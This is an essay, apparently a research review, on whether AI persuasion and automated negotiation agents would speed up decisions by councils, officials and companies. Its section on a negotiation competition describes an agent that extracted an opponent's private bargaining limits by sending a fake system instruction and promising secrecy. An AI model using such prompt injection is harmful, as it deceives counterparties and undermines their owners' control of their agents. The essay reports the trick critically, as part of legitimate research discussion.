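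The most persuasive models also tended to make more mistakes. In the 2025 study, when Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims, because a model they told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

A member of the public can accept 37 claims in 14 minutes and lose nothing if ten of them are false, but a council may have to defend its decision on appeal. If a planning officer needs ten minutes to check each claim, that one conversation leaves her with about six hours of work. The number of claims that makes the AI persuasive could therefore lengthen the evidence-gathering part of the latency, unless she takes the claims on trust.

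### Hard to find, easy to accept

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, offers a theoretical reason why persuasion takes so much skilled labour. He models a persuader who has a stock of facts and must work out whether revealing some selection of them would raise the listener's belief in a conclusion above a given threshold. This is difficult because each fact can change what the others mean. For example, the news that a proposed factory will bring 200 lorries a day counts against it, and an offer to pay for a new road may look like a bribe, but together they can make a sensible case for the factory. The persuader therefore can't judge the facts one at a time, and 40 facts allow about a trillion possible selections.

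Wojtowicz proves that the problem of selecting information to persuade someone is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly find one in every case. His proof shows that a fast general method for persuasion would also quickly solve the "exact cover" problem, which is known to be NP-complete. In that problem, one has to choose sets from an overlapping collection so that each item appears in exactly one of them. So a listener can easily adopt an argument that she would have struggled to construct, even from public information.

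The result concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. The quick check covers only whether the facts would convince the listener if true, so the planning officer still has to find out whether they are true. An AI that searched faster would mainly shorten the time needed to prepare the proposal. In the 2025 study, extra searching helped only modestly. When a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies, open models gained 2.3 points and commercial ones about 0.6.

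### A reader with little time

In a typical conversation, the AI sends six messages of 294 words, which take about seven minutes to read. If the planning officer has thirty files open and gives each new message a minute, she will skim most of that. The results for the slowed-down AI are then a better guide to how she would react, and that AI was only as persuasive as a coached debater.

Someone who reads little might still change her mind. Slowing the AI down reduced its effect from 14 points to roughly 10, and in the 2025 study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o had about 70% of the effect of a conversation with it. But reading little mostly removes the AI's advantage over a very good human persuader, so a company could persuade her about as well by hiring a human specialist.

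Typing speed held the debaters back, but it doesn't limit most official business. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A planning consultant has weeks to write a brief and can include as many claims as she likes. The AI's speed matters more when the officer asks a question. If the consultant takes ten days to answer and an AI answers at once, the decision could come up to ten days sooner, even if the AI's answer is no more persuasive.

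A message also has no effect unless the officer opens it. Ben Tappin, a co-author of both studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's impact depends on how many people see it and how far it moves each of them. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and their co-authors expect most people to keep consuming little political news, which would keep durable changes in public opinion difficult at scale. Both arguments are about mass audiences. Reach is a smaller obstacle for a permit, which depends on a handful of people whose job is to read the application, but their attention is still scarce.

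### From opinion to action

A binding decision requires somebody to sign or vote, which a changed opinion doesn't guarantee. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, which people could sign with their own name and email address. After about seven minutes with an AI, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in one experiment and 19.7 points higher in another.

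The version of the AI that supplied information changed opinions most but raised signatures least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a version that mixed all the techniques tested. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. The researchers compare this to the difference between persuading voters and mobilising them.

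This matters for how long decisions take because many files are waiting on people who have no objection to them. A prompt from an AI is more likely to work on a councillor who likes the factory but hasn't returned a form than on one who opposes it, and it might save a week without changing anyone's mind. However, a councillor who signs for her county takes on much more responsibility than someone who signs a petition.

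In the fourth experiment of the expert comparison, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Relative to the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI was told to explain what individual donations achieve, so this kind of information does seem to affect behaviour. The firm's real campaigns had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, about £36 each. The canvassers probably didn't use all their fundraising skills in a typed chat about £1.

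An AI can also change what people choose without making them value it more. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers pick an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the readers who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot told to promote them. The researchers then offered each reader $1 instead of the book. Only 30 to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, and in a pilot nearly everyone preferred $2. Most readers therefore valued the book they had chosen at less than a dollar, whether or not the chatbot had steered them to it. A negotiator with this skill could probably help parties settle on one of several terms that suit them about equally well,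 which would help in bargaining models where informed parties get stuck between equilibria. It might do little when one party wants much more money, such as a landowner who wants another $200,000.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz experiment that paid people for correct answers and paid human persuaders for talking them into a given answer, right or wrong. People followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%, so Claude still failed in most of these cases. Unlike the humans' influence, Claude's faded over the ten questions. Half of the advice was deliberately bad, and the quiz takers seem to have noticed. Parties to a negotiation that lasts weeks would have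 many more chances to notice bad advice.

### How long a change of mind lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in their expert comparison to rate the policy positions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation four and a half months later. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked to the AI and those who had talked to humans returned at similar rates. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

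The factory decision took fifty weeks. If an AI wins over a councillor in week five and she votes in week fifty, most of the effect will probably have faded. The company would do better to talk to her just before the meeting, which helps it win the vote but doesn't bring the meeting forward. It could also talk to her every month, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, and the quiz experiment gives some reason to doubt it. Decay matters much less where a person can make a binding commitment immediately, as a landowner can by signing a contract the same evening.

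### What a paid chat leaves out

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who talked to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never opt into such a conversation may react differently, and that the AI may have no advantage over a persuader the listener already knows and trusts. They did not test experienced negotiators or politicians. All the conversations were in text, so they can't show how the AI would compare with someone in person, where rapport and standing may count for more. However, the researchers cite experiments in which video added little to the effect of text.

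Changing one's mind in the policy conversations also had no consequences, so a participant who came to favour a new tax position had no reason to reread what she had agreed with. Nobody in the chat argued the other side, whereas a planning officer hears from objectors, who may have an AI of their own. The participants in the expert comparison also didn't know whether their partner was an AI. The effect may be smaller when people know what to expect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found in its pooled experiments that a short warning cut the effect by about 48%.

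Finally, the participants had no colleagues to answer to. A councillor who changes her mind has to explain herself to a committee that the AI hasn't persuaded, and later to voters. Her new opinion might spread through the committee, or she might drop it when questioned. Ratings from people who answer alone can't show which is more likely, but experiments on officials and legislators come closer to doing so.

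## Experiments on whether persuaded individuals make institutions decide faster

Suppose the AI wins over a county councillor, and she still favours the factory when the decision is due. Several other things have to happen before her opinion can bind the county, and researchers have studied some of them much more closely than others.

| Step | In the factory case | What the field studies below measured |
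|---|---|---|
| Attention | A councillor reads the proposal or meets its advocate | Whether mayors and legislators turned up or took a meeting |
| Conviction | She comes to favour the factory | Mayors' beliefs and legislators' public support |
| Authority | She can decide alone, or can bring along the people who decide | No direct comparison, though some officials had far more power than others |
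| Agenda | The clerk puts the land sale on the list for a meeting | Records of which bills moved forward, but no experiment |
| Vote | The council approves the sale | Very little, since most studies count earlier signs of support |
| Execution | Staff draw up the contract and the county signs it | Whether cities put tested reforms into practice |

None of these studies timed a decision from the first proposal to the binding act. They mostly recorded whether officials acted at all, so any conclusion about speed is an inference.

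### Mayors who heard the evidence

Brazilian mayors can make many decisions alone. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether evidence would lead them to adopt a cheap and uncontroversial policy of sending letters that remind people to pay their taxes. At a convention in 2016, the researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on the research and did not invite 937 others. Of those invited, 37.9% came.

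Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and found that 32% of the uninvited group were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation raised adoption by only about 4 points.

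The change in belief lasted much longer than in the laboratory conversations with AI, where more than half of the effect had faded by the follow-up. Up to two years after the session, the mayors and their tax staff still gave estimates of what the letters achieve that were closer to the research figure than the uninvited group's. The mayors had taken home a printed brief that they could pass on, which may have helped.

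In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials read the results of studies on early-childhood programmes. On average, they moved their estimates towards the findings and showed no sign of clinging to their earlier beliefs, though about a quarter did not change their estimates.

So these officials were open to evidence. But if the mayors who attended were otherwise like the rest, about 58% of them were still not sending the letters up to two years later, even though they had heard the case and had the power to act. The letters cost little and bring in money, so they are much easier to approve than a factory, with its lorries and tax relief.

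### Cities that ran the test themselves

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studied officials who needed even less persuading. Thirty American cities had run 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that helps governments test small changes to letters and emails. City staff had helped design each trial, the cities had dealt with legal and political objections beforehand, and the team had presented the results to city leaders. Years later, staff said they remembered the results in 15 cases, and they were right in 14 of them.

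The cities adopted the tested message in 27% of trials. How well it had worked made little difference, as they adopted 30% of the messages with a clear positive effect and 25% of those with no effect or a negative one. Adoption depended much more on whether the city had already been sending that letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted the message in 14 of 21 trials (67%) where they had, and in 6 of 52 (12%) where the letter or email was new. They did not adopt two new messages that had improved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points. Academics and nudge specialists whom the researchers had asked for forecasts expected a gap of 11 percentage points between existing and new messages, but the gap was 55.

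DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this gap to organisational inertia. Someone is already responsible for sending an existing letter, and changing its wording is easy, whereas a new letter needs staff and a place in somebody's routine. The cost of paper and postage doesn't explain the gap, because it was similar for emails. Differences in how well cities are run don't explain it either, because it appeared between trials within the same city. The researchers can't fully rule out that cities were keener from the start on changing letters they already sent.

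They also asked city employees what would most help with adopting messages that had worked. Prioritisation by decision-makers came ahead of funding, staffing and training, and stronger evidence and simple reminders came last.

The staff say they hardly need a better case for a new letter, so an AI would do more good by setting up the mailing. The same probably holds for land sales. A county that sells industrial plots every month has a template, a clerk and a regular agenda item, so its council can act as soon as it is persuaded, but even an enthusiastic county selling its first plot has to set all that up.

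Evidence did matter once a city was going to act. In six trials that had tested several new versions, the city adopted one of them, and in five of the six it chose the version that had worked best. Better arguments may do more to improve an institution's decisions than to change when it makes them.

### Legislators, and who is talking to them

In a legislature, persuading one member secures only one vote. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments with real lobbyists on real bills in two American states. The first involved 81 members of a southern lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues briefed some members in person on four randomly chosen bills each, a legislative staffer gave others the same kind of briefing, and a control group got no briefing. The campaigner met 22 of his 24 legislators,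 and the staffer met 25 of his 29.

Members co-sponsored 16.3% of the bills when nobody had briefed them, 13.5% after the campaigner's briefing and 26.7% after the staffer's. Much of the staffer's lead was luck, because he had been randomly assigned more of the popular bills. After adjusting for that, the staffer's briefings raised co-sponsorship by an estimated 4.0 percentage points (standard error 3.1), and the campaigner's lowered it by an estimated 1.2 (standard error 2.1). Chance could account for either estimate, and probably for the gap between them too. The evidence for the staffer's influence comes partly from an earlier experiment with the same man. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) found that legislators were 60% more likely to support bills on which he had briefed them. In one of those briefings, he pointed out a flaw in a bill's drafting,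 and members who heard it were less likely to co-sponsor the bill and to vote for it.

The other three experiments took place in a northern state. Professional lobbyists emailed legislators, about 200 in each of the first two experiments and 96 in the last, asking them to tweet in favour of education funding. Adding a research summary did not increase tweeting in the first two. In the first, 1.4% of legislators who received the summary tweeted, against 2.9% of those who did not. In the second, the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%. Nobody tweeted in the last. A tweet is a poor stand-in for a vote, and emails are easy to ignore. Still, these results fall far short of the 14-point gain from AI in paid conversations.

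If the staffer's advantage is real, it matters a great deal who an AI works for. A council could be more receptive to a briefing from its own AI than to the same briefing from a company's AI, which would be in the campaigner's position however well it argued.

Camp and colleagues point out that their lobbyists arrived late, when the bills were mostly finished, and that lobbying may work earlier, in setting the agenda or winning over a few gatekeepers. Consistent with this, the lobbyist in their second experiment refused to have his contact with party leaders randomized, so the researchers had to leave the leaders out. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement*, which uses records from three state legislatures, similarly found that lobbying did not win votes on the committees that handled each bill but strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. This is weaker evidence than an experiment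 because lobbyists may simply choose bills that are likely to move. Lobbying was most strongly linked to outcomes when lobbyists opposed a proposal, which suggests that AI persuasion could slow decisions if both sides have it.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models lobbyists as helping legislators who already agree with them, and hardly trying to change minds. They provide policy information, political intelligence and labour so that these legislators can do more of what they already want. An AI could provide this help very cheaply. A friendly councillor who needs an amendment to move the lorries to the northern road could have a draft the same evening instead of waiting two weeks for the county's lawyer.

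### AI in officials' hands

Recent trials have mostly given officials AI to assist them, not to persuade them, so the trials provide more evidence about the work around a decision than about the effect of convincing the people who make it.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool for the officials who decide unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official sends them questions, and the exchange can take weeks, most of them spent waiting for replies. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions. In a randomised trial on past cases, officials with the tool were no faster and asked no better questions than officials without it, although they rated it highly and its questions were clearly better than those in the historical records. The researchers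 had hoped better questions would mean fewer rounds, but a trial on closed cases can't show whether the replies would have come sooner.

In other studies, the results depend on the task. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), people using AI answered questions about documents 34% faster and scored 17% higher for quality. On a data task, they saved no significant time and quality fell by 12%. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports a trial and a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 40%, though they tended to use it less over time.

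A trial closer to the question is under way in Sri Lanka, where de Silva and colleagues (2026) plan to give government officials an AI platform that finds and explains economic research. In their June 2026 registration, they describe the effect of such tools on the use of evidence in policymaking as untested.

### A nine-member board

Without direct measurements, arithmetic can show how much time persuasion might save. Suppose a board has nine members, a plan needs five votes, and each member independently supports it with probability p. The chance of a majority is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of

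C(9,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9−k)

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. With p = 0.45 the chance is 38%. Now let an AI talk to every member and raise p by 14 points, a generous reading of the laboratory effect. With p = 0.59 the chance is 71%. If the board votes afresh each quarter until it agrees, the expected number of votes is 1 divided by that chance, so it falls from 2.6 to 1.4. That saves about sixteen weeks, which would be a very good return on nine conversations.

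Raising each member's probability of support by 14 points raises the plan's chance of passing by 33 points because the board starts close to an even split. If each member already supported the plan with probability 0.7, it would pass 90% of the time, and the AI would save only a tenth of a vote on average.

The result rests on three assumptions, and the evidence above gives reason to doubt all of them.

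Legislators take cues from one another. When members join a new committee mid-term, their usual allies start voting with them more often on that committee's subject, according to *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, a Niskanen Center interview about research on legislators. If the whole board follows one member, the chance of passing is that member's own probability of voting yes, which persuasion raises from 45% to 59%. A persuader who can reach every member therefore gains most when members decide independently.

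Board members who reject a plan in March mostly still dislike it in June. If members never reconsidered, the plan would pass at the first vote or not at all, and persuasion would make approval more likely but no sooner. Real boards fall somewhere between never reconsidering and deciding afresh at each vote, and proposers usually come back with changed terms. The persuasion also wears off, so the AI would have to talk to the members again before each vote.

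**Laboratory effects that carry over.** The 14 points are a shift in agreement among members of the public, not 14 more yes votes in every hundred. The staffer's estimated 4-point effect was on people who hold office, and the best estimate for lobbyists is zero or slightly below.

| Case | Chance of a majority at the first vote | Expected number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 38% | 2.6 |
| AI, with all three assumptions | 71% | 1.4 |
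| AI talks to members before the first vote only | 71% | 1.8 |
| AI gains 4 points instead of 14 | 48% | 2.1 |
| Everyone follows one member, no AI | 45% | 2.2 |
| Everyone follows one member, with AI | 59% | 1.7 |

The weaker cases save half a vote to one vote, still roughly seven to eleven weeks with quarterly meetings. None of them can avoid the wait for the first meeting. They also assume that nobody uses an AI to argue against the plan.

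### When one person can decide

But many decisions don't need a board. A founder who controls her company, or a strong mayor or president, can say yes alone, so one successful conversation might be enough.

The organisations that one conversation could move fastest are often the ones that already decide quickly, so there may be little delay to remove. Suppose a founder returns to a question every week and has a 45% chance of approving it each time. She takes 2.2 weeks on average. If the AI raises that chance to 59%, she takes 1.7 weeks, a saving of less than four days. Persuasion could save much more time if the founder is the obstacle. If she has only a 2% chance of approving each week, the plan waits about a year on average, and raising that chance to 10% would cut the wait to ten weeks. However, a founder that reluctant is a firm opponent, and persuasion effects of the size typically found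 in laboratory experiments would leave her well short of agreeing.

The study of Brazilian mayors comes closest to a test. Its 10-point effect among people with real power is larger than anything the lobbyists achieved, which gives the argument some support, although the policies and the sources of information also differed. But most of the mayors who attended still didn't act. The survey of American city staff suggests why. Staff wanted their leaders to make the work a priority, and a leader can believe in a reform without telling anyone to drop other work for it. So an AI that wants a quick decision from a mayor may do better to ask her to name a responsible person and a date than to keep proving that the policy works.

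Even a strong executive usually needs someone else's consent for larger decisions. Brazilian mayors control how their municipality spends its budget, but they have to negotiate the budget itself with city councillors. Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that cost almost nothing and didn't test whether mayors would adopt an expensive one, such as an early-childhood programme. They acknowledge that changed beliefs may not lead as readily to action on expensive policies.

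Authority could also save time after the decision-maker has made up her mind. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) builds on the economist Eric van den Steen's theory that a strategy works by giving everyone else something to plan around. People follow a strategy more readily when it comes from someone who controls the main decisions than when it comes from an outside adviser, because they trust that she will stick to it. Gans concludes that formal control adds most where people disagree, and least where the strategist is already credible. His paper is a thought experiment about a future AI, with no data, but it suggests why convincing the founder could save more time than convincing her staff. Once she has committed to the factory, her engineers and lawyers can start work on the contract while the other approvals are still pending, though she has no authority over the landowner, the grid operator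 or the council.

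## Tests and company use of automated negotiators

Even a founder who can commit her own company has to agree terms with people she doesn't control, such as landowners and suppliers. Researchers have run almost 200,000 two-party negotiations between AI agents, and several large companies already use software to bargain with their suppliers. The experiments show how often AI agents agree and on what terms, but they mostly count offers and replies, so they offer much less evidence about how many days or weeks a negotiation takes.

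### How many rounds AI agents need

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over a supply contract. The seller can make a good for 30 a unit, the buyer can resell it at 60, and they negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The researchers gave the models the rules, the costs and the method for calculating their profit, but no advice on strategy.

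The study covers 9,840 negotiations. In the main set of 2,160, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational players in the study's theoretical benchmark. The rational players finish sooner partly because a buyer with low demand can show it by ordering little instead of staying silent for months.

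Stronger models negotiated for more rounds than weaker ones. The top models of the three companies averaged 3.25 rounds, the middle tier 2.93 and the oldest, weakest tier 2.75. The extra rounds helped the top models reach better contracts, which captured 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for the weakest tier. Stronger models could also win a larger share for their own side. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the talks lasted 2.46 rounds and the seller earned $931 on average. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, they lasted 2.03 rounds and the seller earned $680. A company that buys a better negotiator may therefore wait slightly longer for a deal but get better terms.

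Some of the extra rounds seem to come from a weakness that better models could overcome. A rational seller who makes the first offer proposes terms that suit a high-demand buyer, and a low-demand buyer replies with a smaller order. The AI sellers instead tended to propose about 60 units, halfway between the two possible levels of demand, and then had to exchange more offers to reach a deal. GPT-5.2 settled in fewer rounds when the researchers let it reason for longer before each offer, with no significant change in total surplus.

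### What an extra round costs

Liang and Xu told the agents that each round of delay would take away 10% to 60% of the deal's value, depending on the run and the side. Under these terms, delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible surplus. Liang and Xu call this a stress test and do not present it as an estimate of what firms lose to delay. A round between two AI agents takes seconds, but in a company the time between offers usually depends far more on human review and approval than on the model's response time.

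The table shows what the 1.73 extra rounds (2.98 minus 1.25) would cost if more time passed between rounds. It uses the earlier buyer and seller example's discount rate of 10% a month, which is high for most companies.

| What happens between offers | Time per round | Value lost in 1.73 extra rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because two agents reply to each other | 10 seconds | Less than a millionth |
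| A manager approves each offer | 1 day | 0.6% |
| A committee approves each offer | 1 week | 4% |
| A board approves each offer | 1 month | 16% |

At this rate, the experiment's mildest case, a 10% loss of value per round, corresponds to offers about a month apart. Extra rounds cause almost no loss of value if people set the agent's limits beforehand and check the contract afterwards, but they cause a large loss if somebody has to approve each offer.

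Deals made by weak models need some check. The researchers told the agents to refuse any deal that would lose them money, but the weakest tier accepted one in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the top tier in none. Nearly all the mistakes came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. Liang and Xu recommend software that calculates both sides' profit before anyone signs, which would take seconds. In their experiment, the software would have exact figures for costs and likely demand, but a real buyer's estimate of demand may be wrong, and checking it can take a person much longer than the bargaining did.

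In one variation of the experiment, the researchers removed all mention of the cost of delay, and the agents took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39 but captured about as much surplus. In another, the agents could exchange only numbers, and the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4% while the number of rounds rose from 2.98 to 3.15. These small changes suggest that the agents reached agreement mainly by finding acceptable terms and that persuasion contributed little, although there is not much to argue about when a formula fixes each side's profit.

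### When the terms are less tidy

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. Liang and Xu cite the latest count of 286 participants and 182,812 negotiations. In the final round, every agent bargained with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

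Agents instructed to be warm, by being friendly and understanding the other side, reached agreement more often than cold ones. Agents instructed to be dominant claimed more value when they reached a deal, but they had longer conversations, which were more likely to end without one. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value.

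Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the warmer agents earned fewer points, so part of their success came from accepting less. An owner who mainly wants a quick signature can use a warm agent, but getting the best price means accepting some risk of no deal. These are correlations, because participants wrote their own instructions and the researchers then used a language model to score them for warmth. The researchers also measured efficiency by the number of turns, so even this many negotiations provide no evidence about how many days a deal takes.

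One of the best agents at claiming value used a trick that would hardly work on a person. It sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening position to its best and final one, and promised that nobody on the other side would see the answer. In many bargaining models, private information causes delay, and this trick extracts that information in a single message. But it would be hard to speed up the economy this way, because an agent's owner who hears of the trick will either fix the flaw or have a person read the messages, which can stretch the time between offers from ten seconds to a day.

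de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, compared language models with more specialised software. They simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers bargain over the price of a route. Nine kinds of negotiating engine took part on each side. Some followed fixed rules, some searched or calculated for the best next offer, and others had learned from examples or by trial and error. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at the same time, so a full market had 81 negotiations running in parallel. Each side had at most six decisions per negotiation.

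The researchers then tested nine language models against three of the engines. The language models did significantly worse than the two strongest engines in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. The models were freely available, had 1 to 72 billion parameters and ran on a single workstation. They were much weaker than the leading commercial systems of 2026, so the result is little evidence of what the best language models can do. It does show that a routine price negotiation may not need a language model, let alone a superhuman one.

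The workstation results also include a rare measurement of clock time. The best language model took about 30 seconds per decision, so its six decisions would take about three minutes. Another model took about 92 seconds, just over the 90-second limit, and got a shipment on only 2.5% of the simulated days. A faster machine would probably fix this.

The freight market had a step after the bargaining that most tests leave out. Once all the pairs had finished, a matching procedure used the agreed prices to decide which shipper would use which carrier. One engine, which had learned to bargain only in one-to-one talks, won a match as a carrier 62% of the time in a balanced market, but 16% of the time when shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them. The simplest rule-based engine won a match at least 93% of the time as a carrier but lost money on average. In a competitive market,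 agreeing on a price does not settle the decision, and an agent can reach many agreements quickly without any of them becoming binding.

None of these experiments had people bargain under the same rules as the machines, so they can't show that AI agents are faster than humans. People also seem to bargain quickly in the laboratory. Liang and Xu cite Davis and Hyndman (2021), who found that human subjects with private information usually reached agreement with limited delay. In a bargaining game with several players, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found that groups of humans and groups of language models achieved comparable total surplus. If laboratory volunteers settle within an hour, much of the delay in real contracts probably comes from conditions the laboratory leaves out. A real landowner has to ask her lawyer and her brother, can't be sure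 the company is able to pay, and has other things to do that week.

### A marketplace without human approval

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, each of whom received a budget of $100. Anthropic's AI model Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's chat system for a week without going back to the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

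The interviews took less than ten minutes each, so all 69 took under twelve hours, or less than four minutes for each of the 186 deals. Anthropic set the length of the experiment at a week and does not report how long individual deals took, so these figures don't measure how quickly deals were reached. The experiment mainly shows what happens when people consent in advance. Each owner decided once to let the agent trade, instead of deciding separately about every item.

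Under that arrangement, agents occasionally made bad purchases. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a worse mistake in a different test, where an agent bought a $900 phone for a buyer who hoped to spend $500. People may tolerate a spare snowboard, but a company whose agent makes a mistake like the phone purchase on a large contract will want a person to approve the next contract. Anthropic says its experiment doesn't reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world.

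Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had the stronger model Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to sales or prices.

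The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as the others did. Of 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 those they got with Haiku. This helps speed in the short run, because somebody who doesn't know she has lost $27 on a bicycle has no reason to reopen the deal. People who find out they got a worse deal, as a company that audits its contracts might, have reason to buy a better agent or check every offer. The sums here were also small enough that few people would bother to check whether they had lost money.

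### Eleven days at Walmart

In 2022, Remko van Hoek and colleagues described a Walmart pilot of negotiation software from a firm called Pactum. The software reached agreements with 64% of the suppliers it negotiated with, and the average turnaround was 11 days.

The software answers at once, so most of the 11 days presumably passed while suppliers read messages, worked out whether they could afford the terms or asked a manager. The software is older than today's language models, but a superhuman model wouldn't have replied any sooner. If a supplier took a little over two days over each of five replies, a better negotiator that found acceptable terms in three exchanges would have cut the 11 days to six or seven. Cutting the time much further would require the supplier to have an agent too, with permission to agree, as in Anthropic's marketplace.

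The 36% of suppliers who didn't agree also raise the average time. Suppose that every automated negotiation takes 11 days and that each failed one passes to a human buyer, who needs another 30. The failed cases then take 41 days, and the average over all suppliers is about 22 days, compared with 30 if the buyer had handled every supplier from the start. The software saves a little over a quarter of the time in this example, although it is nearly three times as fast as the buyer when it succeeds. A better negotiator would save the most time by raising the 64% agreement rate. If 90% of suppliers agreed, the average would fall to 14 days.

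Walmart's result has no comparison group of similar suppliers who dealt with human buyers, and a good one may not exist. Vaccaro and colleagues describe Walmart's platform as handling more contracts than human negotiators could manage one by one. Before such software existed, a company would often have sent a small supplier its standard terms without negotiating. If the supplier used to sign in three days and now bargains for eleven, the software has lengthened the decision, though both sides may still prefer the new contract. The extra capacity goes into more negotiating, as in the earlier example of a company that bargains with twelve counties instead of two.

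Walmart's size may also have raised the rate of agreement. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind the negotiation competition, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it badly. A small supplier with one enormous customer is in that position. If a small firm had used the same software, fewer suppliers might have been willing to spend 11 days negotiating. Suppliers who distrust an automated negotiator can also slow down, even when their alternatives are too poor for them to leave.

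### What nobody has timed

Companies that sell negotiation software make larger claims. Liang and Xu write that Walmart has used Pactum's agents for small contracts across thousands of suppliers, and that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit handle procurement negotiations for large buyers such as Boeing and BP. They mostly cite the vendors' own websites. Vendors benefit from counting only successful negotiations and from measuring time from the software's first message.

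Independent work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether automated negotiators make deals faster. MIT Sloan names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that already use AI agents for supplier deals at scale, but it gives no durations. Vaccaro and colleagues counted turns, and Liang and Xu counted rounds. In July 2026, Liang and Xu still called for field studies of agents that work within real approval and verification procedures. A useful study would randomly assign similar contracts to software or human buyers and record the dates of the first proposal and the signature. It would also have to follow the suppliers who refused, since they take longest.

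### The work before the first offer

Walmart has also bought through electronic auctions, which reportedly took about two hours with up to 150 suppliers. That is far quicker than 11 days, although an auction involves no persuasion. A supplier who tells a human buyer that she can't go any lower may be bluffing, and the buyer has to spend time finding out. In an auction she has to lower her price or lose to a rival, and she and the buyer can both see this immediately. The suppliers also have to be present at the same time, so nobody waits days for a reply.

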